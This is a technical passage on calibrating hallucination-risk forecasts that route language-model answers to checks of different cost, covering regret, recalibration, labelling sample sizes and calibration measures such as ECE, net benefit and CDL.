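A forecaster may make the same kind of error on every answer. Suppose its forecasts are too extreme, so that the true log-odds are half the forecast log-odds. The log-odds of a risk r are the logarithm of its odds, r/(1 − r), so halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds. A forecast of 2% has odds of 1 to 49, so the true odds are 1 to 7 and the true risk is 12.5%. A forecast of 0.1% means a true risk of about 3.1%.

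At H = 100, the 2% forecast leads to choosing the entailment model when the judge is slightly better, with a regret of 0.075. The 0.1% forecast leads to choosing word overlap when the entailment model is much better, with a regret of 0.88. That regret is about twelve times as large, even though the 0.1% forecast is off by 3 points and the 2% forecast is off by more than 10. At H = 1,000, the 2% forecast has no regret because using the judge is the best action at both 2% and 12.5%, while the regret for the 0.1% forecast rises to 1.35.

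The same forecaster overstates high risks, giving 98% when the true figure is 87.5%. At H = 100, this does not change the choice of action, because both figures lead to the judge. All of the harm comes from answers that the forecaster rates as safe.

An overconfident forecast can even be worse than no forecast. Suppose half of all answers get a forecast of 0.1% and half get about 19%. With true log-odds half as large, the actual risks are 3.1% and 32.5%, for a base rate of 17.8%. The ranking of the two groups is correct. These are the average costs per answer at H = 100:

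| Policy | First half | Second half | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the raw forecasts | Word overlap | Judge model | 1.68 |
| Ignore them and send everything to the judge | Judge model | Judge model | 1.53 |
| Follow corrected forecasts | Entailment | Judge model | 1.24 |

The forecasts are worth 0.29 per answer after correction, but without correction the operator would do better to switch the forecaster off.

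Medical statisticians have studied this problem for models that predict disease. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated models with different kinds of miscalibration and measured their *net benefit*:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

A threshold of 20% gives false positives a weight of one quarter, so finding one case is worth four unnecessary treatments. If the threshold is t, treating a patient whose true risk is r adds (r − t)/(1 − t) on average. The average loss from wrongly treating or not treating that patient is therefore |r − t|/(1 − t), which is the regret formula in different units.

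Van Calster and Vickers simulated models with one normally distributed predictor, using event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. For each combination, they generated 500,000 observations with perfectly calibrated risks, then shifted or stretched the log-odds. This left the ranking unchanged, so any loss came from calibration alone. They called a model harmful if it did worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

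Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but good discrimination lessened the damage. Underestimating risk was sometimes harmful at thresholds below the event rate, as was overestimating it at thresholds above. Forecasts that were too extreme could cause harm at thresholds on either side of the event rate. Forecasts that were too close to the average lost some value but never became harmful, because they only moved the policy toward treating everyone alike.

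At H = 100, every threshold on the default menu is below RAGTruth's base rate of 17.8% for question answering. This suggests that underestimating risk is the error most likely to make a forecaster worse than checking every answer heavily.

Their case study is close to the halved log-odds above. A model trained on 150 testicular cancer patients in Norway predicted whether tissue left after chemotherapy was benign. On 315 patients in Indiana, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the best-fitting correction multiplied its log-odds by 0.53. The model did worse than treating everyone as positive at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than treating everyone as negative between 0.65 and 0.90. After recalibration, it did no worse than either default.

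Calibration matters only at the thresholds in use. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, prove this for a single threshold and a score that rises with true risk. Among all corrections that preserve the ranking, net benefit is highest if and only if the forecasts are calibrated at that threshold. A guard menu with three thresholds needs forecasts that are calibrated at all three, and errors elsewhere matter only if they move an answer across a threshold.

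### Director-AI's forecaster and selector

Director-AI's pre-generation forecaster shows how a useful ranking can lead to poor decisions. On the project's own labelled set, it has an AUROC of 0.72. Its mean forecast risk is 0.43 for well-specified prompts grounded in the store and 0.67 for prompts that are vague or lack supporting facts. The documentation calls the forecaster a triage aid and the separation "real but modest". All these results are the developer's own, and ANULUM's *Real-time LLM hallucination guardrail* presents the software as both open source and a commercial product.

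The forecast is a weighted average of hand-designed signals, so a value of 0.43 doesn't necessarily mean that 43% of answers will be ungrounded. The published results don't include the actual rate for either group of prompts. If 2% of answers to the well-specified prompts are ungrounded, a forecast of 0.43 has a regret of 0.66 at H = 100, which is more than the 0.40 cost of handling the answer correctly.

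At this H, both group averages would send a prompt to the judge, so a rule that sends everything to the judge would treat a typical prompt of either kind the same way as the forecaster does. The two averages select different actions only if a threshold falls between 0.43 and 0.67. The threshold between the entailment model and the judge falls in that range when H is between about 17 and 27, and the threshold between the judge and human review does when H is between about 300 and 465. Individual forecasts vary around these averages, so some prompts would still get different treatment at other values of H.

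The forecaster uses its own cut-offs of 0.34 and 0.66 to recommend what to do, and its recommendations match the labels 90% of the time. These cut-offs suit the scale of its scores but aren't based on catch rates or H, so the 90% match doesn't justify putting the same scores into the expected-cost formula.

The selector's decision accuracy of 1.00 on the benchmark reflects only its arithmetic, not the quality of the forecast. If the supplied risk is 0.43 but the true risk is 0.02, the selector picks the judge and is scored as correct, because the judge is the best action at 0.43. To test the forecast, the operator needs answers with known outcomes to compare the cost of the chosen actions with what other policies would have cost.

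### Regret that recalibration can't remove

Correcting the forecasts removes only part of the regret. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, separate the two parts for a choice between two actions. They start from the calibration curve c(p), which gives the observed frequency of the event among cases with a forecast of p. The best decision anyone can make from the forecast alone is to replace p with c(p) and compare the result with the threshold. *Calibration regret* is the gap between the system's decision and that one:

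calibration regret at p = (catch_j − catch_i) × H × |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise

This is the earlier formula with the observed frequency in place of the true risk, so an operator can estimate the result from labelled answers without knowing any individual answer's risk. When false alarms carry a penalty, the extra false-alarm rate times B is added to the first factor. If the calibration curve never falls as forecasts rise, moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting the forecasts.

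*Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines regret similarly, comparing the decisions made with those from the best possible map from forecasts to actions. A weaker definition considers only the actions, such as whether every answer sent to the entailment model should have gone to the judge. This can miss mistakes that affect only some of those answers. Suppose half the answers sent to the entailment model have a forecast of 1% and a true risk of 1%, while the other half have a forecast of 10% and a true risk of 16%. The average risk is 8.5%, so the entailment model looks like the right choice for the group. But the second half should have gone to the judge, with a regret of 0.32 each at H = 100. An operator can't discover this from a log of actions alone, so the log should also include the forecasts.

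The other part of regret arises when answers with different true risks get the same forecast. Suppose a forecast of 10% covers two equally common kinds of answer, one with a risk of 2% and one with a risk of 18%. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, so it has no calibration regret. At H = 100, both kinds go to the entailment model, which is the right choice only for the first. The second has a regret of 0.46, so the average regret is 0.23. If the two risks were 9% and 11%, the average would be zero, because the entailment model would be the right choice for both.

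Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this *grouping regret*. It depends on the *grouping loss*, which is the variance of the true risks among answers with the same forecast. The variance alone doesn't determine the regret, because it doesn't show how many risks are on the wrong side of the threshold. It does set limits:

- Some variance may be harmless, because all the true risks could still be on the same side of the threshold as their average. Any variance beyond the largest harmless amount causes regret at least in proportion to the excess.
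- The upper limit grows roughly with the standard deviation when the average risk is near the threshold, and shrinks as the average moves away from it.

In the example with risks of 2% and 18%, the variance is 0.0064. The limits for the choice between the entailment model and the judge are 0.035 and 0.234, so the actual figure of 0.23 is almost the worst possible. When the average risk is exactly at the threshold, any variance causes regret, and recalibration can't help because the average is already correct.

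Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these estimates on hate-speech detection, using 6 pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They estimated the calibration regret, then measured how much recalibrating the model improved its decisions. The estimate explained most of the variation in the improvement (r² = 0.88). Expected calibration error, which averages the gap between forecast and frequency over all forecasts, and three similar measures predicted the improvement very poorly. These measures include every gap, even those that never change a decision.

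They then tried methods that can separate unlike cases, such as fine-tuning the model's last layer. Estimated grouping regret correlated with the gain over recalibration alone at an r² of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for standard measures of calibration and performance. The sum of the two estimates correlated with the total gain from fine-tuning at an r² of 0.83. The result for grouping regret is weaker partly because the method uses the midpoint between the two limits as its estimate. The estimator also captures only some of the variance, so actual gains tended to be larger than predicted.

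More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a rising step function. An operator who has already recalibrated and still has high regret should therefore look for a forecaster that can tell more answers apart, or correct forecasts separately for different groups. This may take much more computing. Stacked boosted trees, one of the methods tested, took ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

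These results come from text classification with thresholds covering almost the whole range from 0 to 1, but guard menus often have all their thresholds near 0. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the calibration curve with 15 equally filled bins, and the lowest bin could easily contain two of a guard menu's thresholds when H is large. Estimating regret for a guard menu therefore needs finer bins near 0, and more labelled answers to fill them.

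In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that language models have this grouping problem. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model now several generations old, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people, and estimated its confidence by checking whether repeated answers agreed. Over all the questions, the confidence scores were close to the share of correct answers. The scores were satisfactory for American and French people, but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

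The estimated lower limit on grouping loss in that test was 0.0021, which corresponds to a typical spread of a few percentage points. That spread is several times the 0.0054 threshold for the default menu at H = 100, although it looks negligible on a calibration plot. Chen and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether passages supported them. In a document system, the corresponding groups might be languages, document types or customers with unusual contracts.

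### Whether to err on the side of caution

Raising every forecast or lowering every threshold as a safety margin usually increases the average cost, even though forecasts that are too low can cost a lot. Suppose an answer has a forecast of 5%, and the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. At H = 100, the entailment model costs 0.30 if the risk is 1% and 1.10 if it is 9%. The average is 0.70, the same as its expected cost when the risk is exactly 5%. The judge averages 1.15, so choosing it to be safe adds 0.45 to the average cost.

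This works because each action's expected loss changes linearly with risk, so only the average risk matters and not how uncertain it is. The threshold already includes the large loss from a missed hallucination, so adding a margin counts that loss twice. Uncertainty matters if the operator can gather more information before acting, or if a very large loss would be ruinous.

Raising a forecast to account for uncertainty can look like caution when it is only correct averaging. If the forecast is 0.3%, but the true odds are equally likely to be ten times as high or ten times as low, the risk is either 2.9% or 0.03%, and the correct forecast is the average, about 1.5%. This is higher than 0.3% because a risk near zero has much more room to be higher than lower. At H = 100, the right action is therefore to use the entailment model, although a forecast of 0.3% would lead to choosing word overlap.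 An operator with labelled answers can find the average directly by measuring the share of ungrounded answers among those with a forecast of 0.3%.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a decision-maker who knows only a limit α on how far forecasts can be from observed frequencies. They choose the threshold that minimises the largest regret possible within that limit. For a low threshold t, when the limit applies at every forecast value, the answer is:

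- t, if t is at least α
- 2t − α, if t is between α/2 and α
- 0, if t is below α/2, which means using the heavier action for every answer

For a single forecast p, the true risk could be anywhere from p − α to p + α, except that it can't be negative. The worst regret from acting is proportional to the distance from the threshold t down to the lowest possible risk, and the worst regret from not acting is proportional to the distance from t up to the highest. If p is at least α, these distances are equal when p = t. If p is smaller than α, the lowest possible risk is zero, and the distances are equal when p = 2t − α. A mirror-image rule applies to thresholds near 1.

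Using the criterion therefore means deciding as though the true risk were at the midpoint of its possible range. Rothblum and Yona give the example of a patient with a forecast of 4% and a treatment threshold of 5%. If forecasts can be off by 3 points, the range is 1% to 7%, the midpoint is 4%, and the rule is not to treat. If they can be off by 8 points, the range is 0% to 12%, the midpoint is 6%, and the rule is to treat. The 5% threshold already accounts for the serious harm of missing a case, so the extra caution arises only because risk can't fall below zero.

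Applying this rule to one threshold at a time can change a guard menu substantially. At H = 100, a limit of 15 points lowers the threshold between the entailment model and the judge from 0.114 to 0.079. The threshold between word overlap and the entailment model falls from 0.0054 to 0.0009 if forecasts can be off by one point, and to zero if they can be off by 1.1. Few forecasters could guarantee that accuracy, so an operator who followed the rule would stop using word overlap altogether.

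A limit on the average error leads to still more caution, because it allows large errors at particular forecasts. If the average error can be as high as 15 points, the threshold for the judge falls from 0.114 to the lowest value on the forecast scale.

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. The cautious thresholds helped when the model was trained on few patients. With more training data, thresholds that allowed for a large error made decisions worse. For a well-calibrated model, thresholds based on its actual average error gave a small gain, but those based on its largest error often reduced net benefit. The largest error tended to occur at high forecasts, where there were few patients, and the rule allowed for the same error in low forecasts that were already sound.

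Their strongest argument for caution came from a model trained without data on which patients had suffered a lack of oxygen. Its forecasts for those patients were poorly calibrated, and at some thresholds using the model for them was worse than not using it. Assuming an average error of 20 points effectively removed the harm. The comparable situation for a guard system is a new customer or document type with no labelled answers yet. Once labels exist, the measured frequency is a better guide than the worst case.

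Even a decision-maker who plans for the worst case may not need to adjust the forecasts. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove that taking forecasts at face value gives the best guaranteed result if the forecasts meet *decision calibration*, a condition weaker than full calibration. For a guard menu, decision calibration means that among the answers sent to each action, the average forecast equals the share that are ungrounded.

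This is again because costs are linear in risk. If the answers sent to the entailment model have an average risk of 3%, their average cost at H = 100 is 0.50, no matter how the risk is spread among them. The condition fixes that average, so the cost of following the forecasts is known in advance. The condition also allows every forecast to be exactly right, and in that case any other rule would cost at least as much. Some of the answers sent to the entailment model may be better sent to the judge, but the guarantee doesn't identify which ones.

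## Testing calibration where the thresholds lie

An operator can use a sample of labelled answers to check whether forecasts are calibrated within each action's range and how much loss any miscalibration causes. The operator draws the sample, plots the calibration curve, compares the mean forecast with the observed hallucination rate in each action's range, and computes the expected loss on held-out answers.

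### Drawing the sample

The sample has to come from the traffic the system will route, including answers it released unchecked. Labels gathered only from flagged answers or user complaints leave out most of the failures that low forecasts cause. Reviewers should label answers without seeing the forecasts.

Answers written from the same source text tend to fail together. Liu and colleagues had six answers for each source text in RAGTruth, so they kept all six together in every split between training and test data, and resampled whole source texts rather than single answers when computing intervals. If the correlation between answers to the same text is 0.2, six of them carry about as much information as three independent answers, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

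Results should be reported separately for each type of task. When Liu and colleagues accepted the half of all answers that their model rated safest, 14.1% of the accepted answers were ungrounded. When they instead accepted the half rated safest within each task, 6.7% of the accepted answers were ungrounded for question answering and 53.6% for text written from structured data.

### Plotting the calibration curve

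The traditional curve sorts answers into bins by forecast and plots each bin's observed rate. Its shape can change with the choice of bins, so Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use isotonic regression instead. The method sorts the answers by forecast and marks each one 0 if grounded and 1 if ungrounded. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease. The outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, explains that each flat stretch works as a bin whose edges come from the data.

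This curve can understate risk near zero, because it is exactly zero up to the lowest forecast given to any ungrounded answer in the sample. If the 300 answers with the lowest forecasts are all grounded, the curve puts their risk at 0, but the data are compatible with a risk of up to about 1%, nearly twice the 0.0054 threshold between word overlap and the entailment model. The operator should therefore add Wilson or exact binomial intervals to the plot, since the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width when every answer is grounded. A logarithmic forecast axis also helps, because a linear one squeezes both lower thresholds into its first percent.

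Isotonic regression can't show a calibration curve that falls. A forecast based on word overlap may produce one, because a copied sentence with one wrong number can score as safer than an accurate paraphrase. A binned curve beside the isotonic one would show the fall.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes in each action's range

Suppose an operator labels 3,500 answers from a system that uses the default menu at H = 100. These figures are invented and leave out false alarms.

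| Action and forecast range | Share of traffic | Labels | Mean forecast | Ungrounded | Observed rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 0.018–0.54% | 30% | 2,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 1.5% (1.1–2.1%) |
| Entailment, 0.54–11.4% | 50% | 1,000 | 4% | 45 | 4.5% (3.4–6.0%) |
| Judge model, above 11.4% | 20% | 500 | 40% | 125 | 25% (21–29%) |

The forecasts for the judge are 15 points too high on average, but the judge is still the best action at a risk of 25%. The forecasts for word overlap are only 1.2 points too low, but the whole interval for the observed rate is above 0.54%, so these answers should go to the entailment model. If there are enough labels, each range is worth splitting into two or three bands, because an average can hide a badly placed subgroup.

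### Computing the cost

In the last step, the operator scores each policy on the labelled answers by adding the action's cost to the loss from any miss. The sample has disproportionately many low forecasts, so the operator has to weight each forecast range by its share of traffic. The base rate is 7.7% with this weighting and 5.7% without it.

| Policy | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|
| Judge model for everything | 1.23 |
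| Entailment for everything | 0.97 |
| Follow the forecasts | 0.88 |
| Follow the forecasts, but use entailment in place of word overlap | 0.78 |

The forecasts are worth having, since they beat the best fixed action by 0.09. Changing the action for the lowest range would save another 0.10, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.16. The sampling error in that estimate comes entirely from the 2,000 labels in the lowest range, because the action changes only for those answers. The operator thought of this change after seeing the labels, which tends to make it look better than it is, so the saving needs to be confirmed on new labels.

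Running the actual checks on the labelled answers gives a better estimate than assuming a catch rate.

### What expected calibration error misses

Expected calibration error reduces the calibration curve to one number. The usual version sorts n answers into bins and averages the gaps, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean forecast in bin b − observed rate in bin b|

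The audit above has an ECE of 0.036 when the three ranges are used as bins and weighted by traffic share. The judge's range contributes 0.030 of that, although every answer in it gets the right check. The word-overlap range contributes less than 0.004 but accounts for all the regret found in the audit.

Most software uses equal-width bins instead, often ten. The lowest bin then covers 0 to 10%, which includes both lower thresholds at H = 100 and about 87% of the entailment range. Suppose half of all answers have a forecast of 0.2% and a true risk of 4%, while the other half have a forecast of 8% and a true risk of 4.2%. The bin's mean forecast and observed rate are both 4.1%, so ECE is zero. But the first half gets a word-overlap check when it should get an entailment check, and the average cost is about 1.2 instead of 0.6.

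Finer bins would expose that error, but ECE could still be small when the forecasts lead to bad decisions. If every forecast is 0.3% and the true risk is 1.3%, ECE is only 0.01, yet every answer gets the wrong check. ECE can also be large when the errors don't change any decisions. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe rain forecasts of 40% and 60% when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same choices if they knew the true frequencies.

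ECE also depends on which probability is used to compute it. Many studies of classifiers use the confidence in the predicted label. A 5% risk forecast then becomes 95% confidence in "grounded", and a 95% risk forecast becomes 95% confidence in "ungrounded", so both fall in the same bin. Suppose the true risks are 10% and 100%, and the two forecasts are equally common. The labels are right 90% and 100% of the time, which averages to 95% and matches the confidence, so this version of ECE is zero. ECE on the probability of being ungrounded is 0.05, because both forecasts are 5 percentage points too low. Only this second version is relevant to routing, because the thresholds apply to risk.

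Even the right version is hard to estimate. Random variation in each bin counts as error, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 answers in each of ten equal bins would have an estimated ECE of about 0.03. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that if forecasts can take any value, no method can reliably estimate ECE for every possible distribution of data. Reliable estimation becomes possible when forecasts take a limited number of values, because each value then recurs often enough to measure how often the predicted event occurs.

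Some evaluations replace ECE with a test at chosen operating points. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set a target error rate, tune a cutoff to meet it on one set of labelled answers, and measure the error rate among the answers released from another set. Their *target calibration error* is the average size of the gap between the two rates for targets from 5% to 30%. For one small model answering biomedical questions, scores based on how much the model's answers varied let through far more errors than the strict targets allowed. The measure penalizes error rates below the target as much as those above it, so operators should also plot the achieved rates. Because it tests the tuned cutoff and not the probabilities, it is more useful to an operator with a target error rate than to one choosing among checks with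 different costs.

### How many labels the thresholds require

Testing calibration near a low threshold takes many labeled answers. If the true risk is r, the chance of finding no ungrounded answers among n is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. An operator therefore needs about 556 labeled answers, none of them ungrounded, to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.0054.

A good forecaster can easily fail this test. If the true risk is 0.2%, 556 answers will contain no failures only about a third of the time. Labelling about 1,950 answers and allowing up to five failures gives the same confidence, and the forecaster would pass about 80% of the time if the true risk is 0.2%.

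Estimating a rate takes more labels than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate r to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the operator needs roughly

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

Estimating a rate near 0.0054 with a margin of error of 0.002 requires about 5,200 answers. Near the judge's threshold of 0.114, a margin of 0.02 requires only about 970.

It would take nearly 17,000 answers without a failure to show that a rate is below 0.00018, the threshold for releasing an answer unchecked. Running word overlap on every answer makes more sense. If false alarms are negligible, this costs at most 0.01 more per answer than making the best choice between running word overlap and releasing the answer unchecked.

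All these counts are for answers with forecasts near the threshold. If only 10% of traffic is in that band, a random sample would need 52,000 labels to include 5,200 from it. But the forecasts are available before anyone labels the answers, so the operator can label 5,200 answers from the band and perhaps 2,000 from everywhere else, for a total of 7,200, about a seventh as many.

Weighting each label by its band's share of traffic divided by its band's share of the labels corrects for the uneven sampling. In the audit above, the weights are 0.525 for word overlap, 1.75 for entailment and 1.4 for the judge. The audit used 3,500 labels, whereas a random sample would have needed about 6,700 to include 2,000 from the word-overlap band. Every band needs some labels, because weighting cannot make up for a band that has none.

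Labelling mistakes also matter more when the risk is low. If the true risk is 0.2% but reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of grounded answers as ungrounded, the observed rate is about 0.7%, and an accurate forecaster appears to underestimate the risk. Having someone re-examine every answer marked ungrounded removes most of this error, and it takes little work because the low bands contain few such answers. Failures that reviewers missed need a different check, such as a second review of a random sample of the answers marked grounded.

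### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and its observed rate, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed rates and the base rate. It is higher when the forecasts separate risky answers from safe ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

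If every forecast in the audit equals the mean for its range, the score is 0.0046 − 0.0077 + 0.0711 = 0.0680. Because of the squaring, the reliability term gives even less weight than ECE does to miscalibration that leads to wrong decisions. About 99% of the term comes from the judge's range, where no decision is wrong, and about 1% from the word-overlap range.

The operator has to bin continuous forecasts before using Murphy's formula, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that binning can make the reliability term unstable and biased. To avoid choosing bins, Dimitriadis and colleagues score the raw forecasts, the same forecasts after isotonic regression, and a constant forecast at the base rate. The difference between the first two scores measures miscalibration, and the difference between the last two measures discrimination.

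Their decomposition works for any proper scoring rule, so it also works for the menu's costs. In the audit, forecasting the base rate for every answer would send everything to entailment at a cost of 0.97. Discrimination saves 0.19 and miscalibration adds 0.10, for an actual cost of 0.88. These are amounts the operator would save or lose, unlike the parts of the Brier score. Isotonic regression is scored on the same labels it is fitted to, so the estimated cost of miscalibration tends to be too high in small samples.

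### Net benefit at one threshold or several

Net benefit evaluates one threshold at a time. At 0.0054, an answer counts as flagged if the forecast sends it to entailment or the judge. In the audit, following the forecasts at this threshold has a net benefit of 0.0691, which is worse than the 0.0720 from flagging every answer. At 0.114, following them has a net benefit of 0.031, compared with zero for flagging nothing and −0.042 for flagging everything, so an operator who saw only this result would miss the problem at 0.0054.

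Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show how net benefit is related to expected cost:

net benefit at t = base rate − (expected loss at t) / (1 − t)

The loss here is relative to perfect knowledge of the outcome. A miss adds 1 − t to it and an unnecessary flag adds t. Multiplying a difference in net benefit by the product of 1 − t, H and the difference in catch rates converts it into the menu's units. The shortfall at 0.0054 is 0.0029, which converts to 0.10 per answer, the same saving as before.

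Because the net benefit formula divides by 1 − t, averaging net benefit over several thresholds doesn't give an average loss. For an operator who knows only a range of thresholds, Flores and colleagues propose a bounded Brier score, which averages the loss over that range alone. This answers medical statisticians' objection that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. The bounded score is computed by moving any forecast outside the range to the nearest end, taking the squared error, and adjusting it by a term that depends only on the outcome.

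If H is between 50 and 200, the default menu's threshold for entailment is between 0.0027 and 0.0109, and its threshold for the judge is between 0.057 and 0.229. The operator can compute a bounded score for each range, but averaging the menu's cost over several values of H is simpler and includes every threshold at once. If H could vary by a factor of a hundred, the values should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, or the largest ones will dominate the average.

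### Measures for decisions nobody has specified

A company that sells a detector may not know its customers' costs. Several measures cover this case by evaluating forecasts on the decision for which they perform worst.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, define *U-calibration error* as the largest loss from following the forecasts instead of the base rate, under any proper scoring rule with bounded values. A forecaster with a good Brier score can still cause such a loss. In their example, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always predicts 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.20 beats the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But someone who should act whenever the risk exceeds 10% gains 0.3 per round by following the forecasts and 0.4 by using the base rate, because the event still happens after one in five forecasts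 of 0%, which is often enough to justify acting.

An operator can approximate U-calibration error to within a factor of two by trying each threshold on its own and taking the largest loss. A value of zero means no user would do better with the base rate, but it doesn't mean the forecasts are calibrated. Hu and Wu give an example in which the forecast is 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. No user does worse with these forecasts than with a constant 50%, so U-calibration error is zero.

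Hu and Wu's *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing the forecasts with their corrected versions. It is always between the square of ECE and twice ECE. For a single known menu, the same calculation gives the calibration regret that Perez-Lebel and colleagues compute from the calibration curve.

CDL gives a weak guarantee when misses have a high cost. With the default menu at H = 100, the costs for an ungrounded answer differ by up to 96 units, so a CDL of 0.01 still allows a loss of 0.96 units per answer, almost the cost of using the judge.

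CDL is also impossible to estimate directly if forecasts are continuous. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Each forecast appears only once in any finite sample, so a correction could replace it with the actual outcome and seem to gain a lot. CDL computed on the sample is therefore at least 1/9 however many labels there are, although the true value is zero.

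Rossellini and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors over intervals. Their *cutoff calibration error* is

the largest value, over all intervals of forecasts, of |sum of (outcome − forecast) for answers in the interval| / n

This calibration error is computed by sorting the answers by forecast, keeping a running total of outcome minus forecast starting from zero, and dividing the gap between the highest and lowest totals by the number of answers. With two possible actions, a correction that preserves the order of the forecasts can reduce the average loss by at most twice this error, on the scale used for net benefit.

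In the audit, cutoff calibration error is 0.030, all of it from the judge's range. At the 0.0054 threshold, this error implies only that such a correction would save at most 2.1 per answer, while the estimated saving is 0.10. The proven limit on sampling error is also loose, at 0.22 with 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, so resampling the labelled answers would give a more useful interval.

Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to order-preserving corrections by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues object that the restriction leaves out real errors. In their simulations, cutoff calibration error stopped tracking the loss when the best correction reversed the order of some forecasts. Their claim that it also misses overconfidence is too broad, because halving the log-odds can correct overconfidence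 while preserving the order. For guard systems, the objection is strongest when forecasts depend on word overlap.

Their alternative, *soft-binned CDL*, randomly rounds each forecast up or down to a grid and adjusts the grid's spacing to the size of the error. It covers every kind of correction, provided that users round forecasts the same way before acting. This rounding is a problem for a guard menu. If soft-binned CDL is 0.01, the grid points are 1/128 (about 0.8%) apart. A forecast of 0.3% then rounds to zero 62% of the time, and the system releases those answers unchecked.

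| Measure | What a value of zero means | Labels needed to halve the sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | No user would do better with the base rate | About 4 times as many |
| CDL | No user loses by trusting the forecasts | No number is enough for continuous forecasts |
| Binned ECE, with more bins as labels increase | No user who rounds forecasts to the bins loses much | About 8 times as many |
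| Cutoff calibration error | No order-preserving correction would help | About 4 times as many |
| Soft-binned CDL | No user loses by trusting the forecasts | Slightly more than 4 times as many |

### Choosing a measure

If the costs are known, the main measure should be the menu's expected cost on held-out answers, compared with the expected cost of the best fixed action and with the menu's expected cost after recalibration. Comparing forecasts with outcomes in each action's range then shows where any loss arises.

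If only a range of costs is known, the operator should average the expected cost over that range, or use a bounded Brier score for each threshold. Checking the two ends of the range separately also helps, because the forecaster with the best average may still do worse than a fixed action at one of them.

If the costs are unknown, U-calibration error tests whether some users would be better off without the forecasts, and soft-binned CDL or cutoff calibration error tests whether the probabilities need correcting. A supplier should also publish the calibration curve, with its intervals and the number of labels for forecasts near zero, so that customers can compute the regret at their own thresholds.

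## How well calibrated current forecasters and detectors are

Detectors that read a finished answer and return a probability are mostly overconfident, and the size of their calibration error depends more on the data than on the detector. For forecasts made from the prompt alone, the attention-probe study by Miftakhova and Zaytsev measures ranking but not calibration.

### Forecasts made before generation

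Each attention probe estimates the share of a model's sampled answers that will be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested the probes on five models with up to nine billion parameters. AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied paragraph. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions, whose questions come from web searches, and from 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also asked the model beforehand whether it could answer, and used the probability of "no" as the risk. This method's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.61, little better than chance.

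The probes may give sensible probabilities, because they are trained to minimise a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. But the researchers chose when to stop training using AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

One of their side experiments shows how little AUROC reveals about whether a probe's output can be used as an error rate. They trained some probes on a substitute target, which compares the probabilities the model assigned to its wrong and right answers. This target is not an error rate, yet on Natural Questions these probes had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.741 for probes trained on the real error rate. (On SQuAD the substitute did much worse.) Someone who saw only the Natural Questions results couldn't tell which probe's output belongs in an expected-cost formula.

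Two features of the training data could shift the forecasts up or down. First, the error rates come from answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how varied the samples are, and a product that uses a lower temperature will have different error rates. Second, an automatic rule marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer or is similar enough to it. If that rule wrongly failed 2% of good answers, even the safest prompts would seem too risky for word overlap at H = 100.

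The evidence on groundedness is weaker. RAGTruth has no rule for marking answers automatically, and measuring an error rate by hand would mean labelling ten answers to every prompt, so Miftakhova and Zaytsev used probes trained on one label per prompt. The AUROCs were 0.56 for Llama-2-7B, 0.67 for Llama-2-13B and 0.65 for Mistral-7B. Probes that read the finished answer did no better on average, at 0.56, 0.60 and 0.65.

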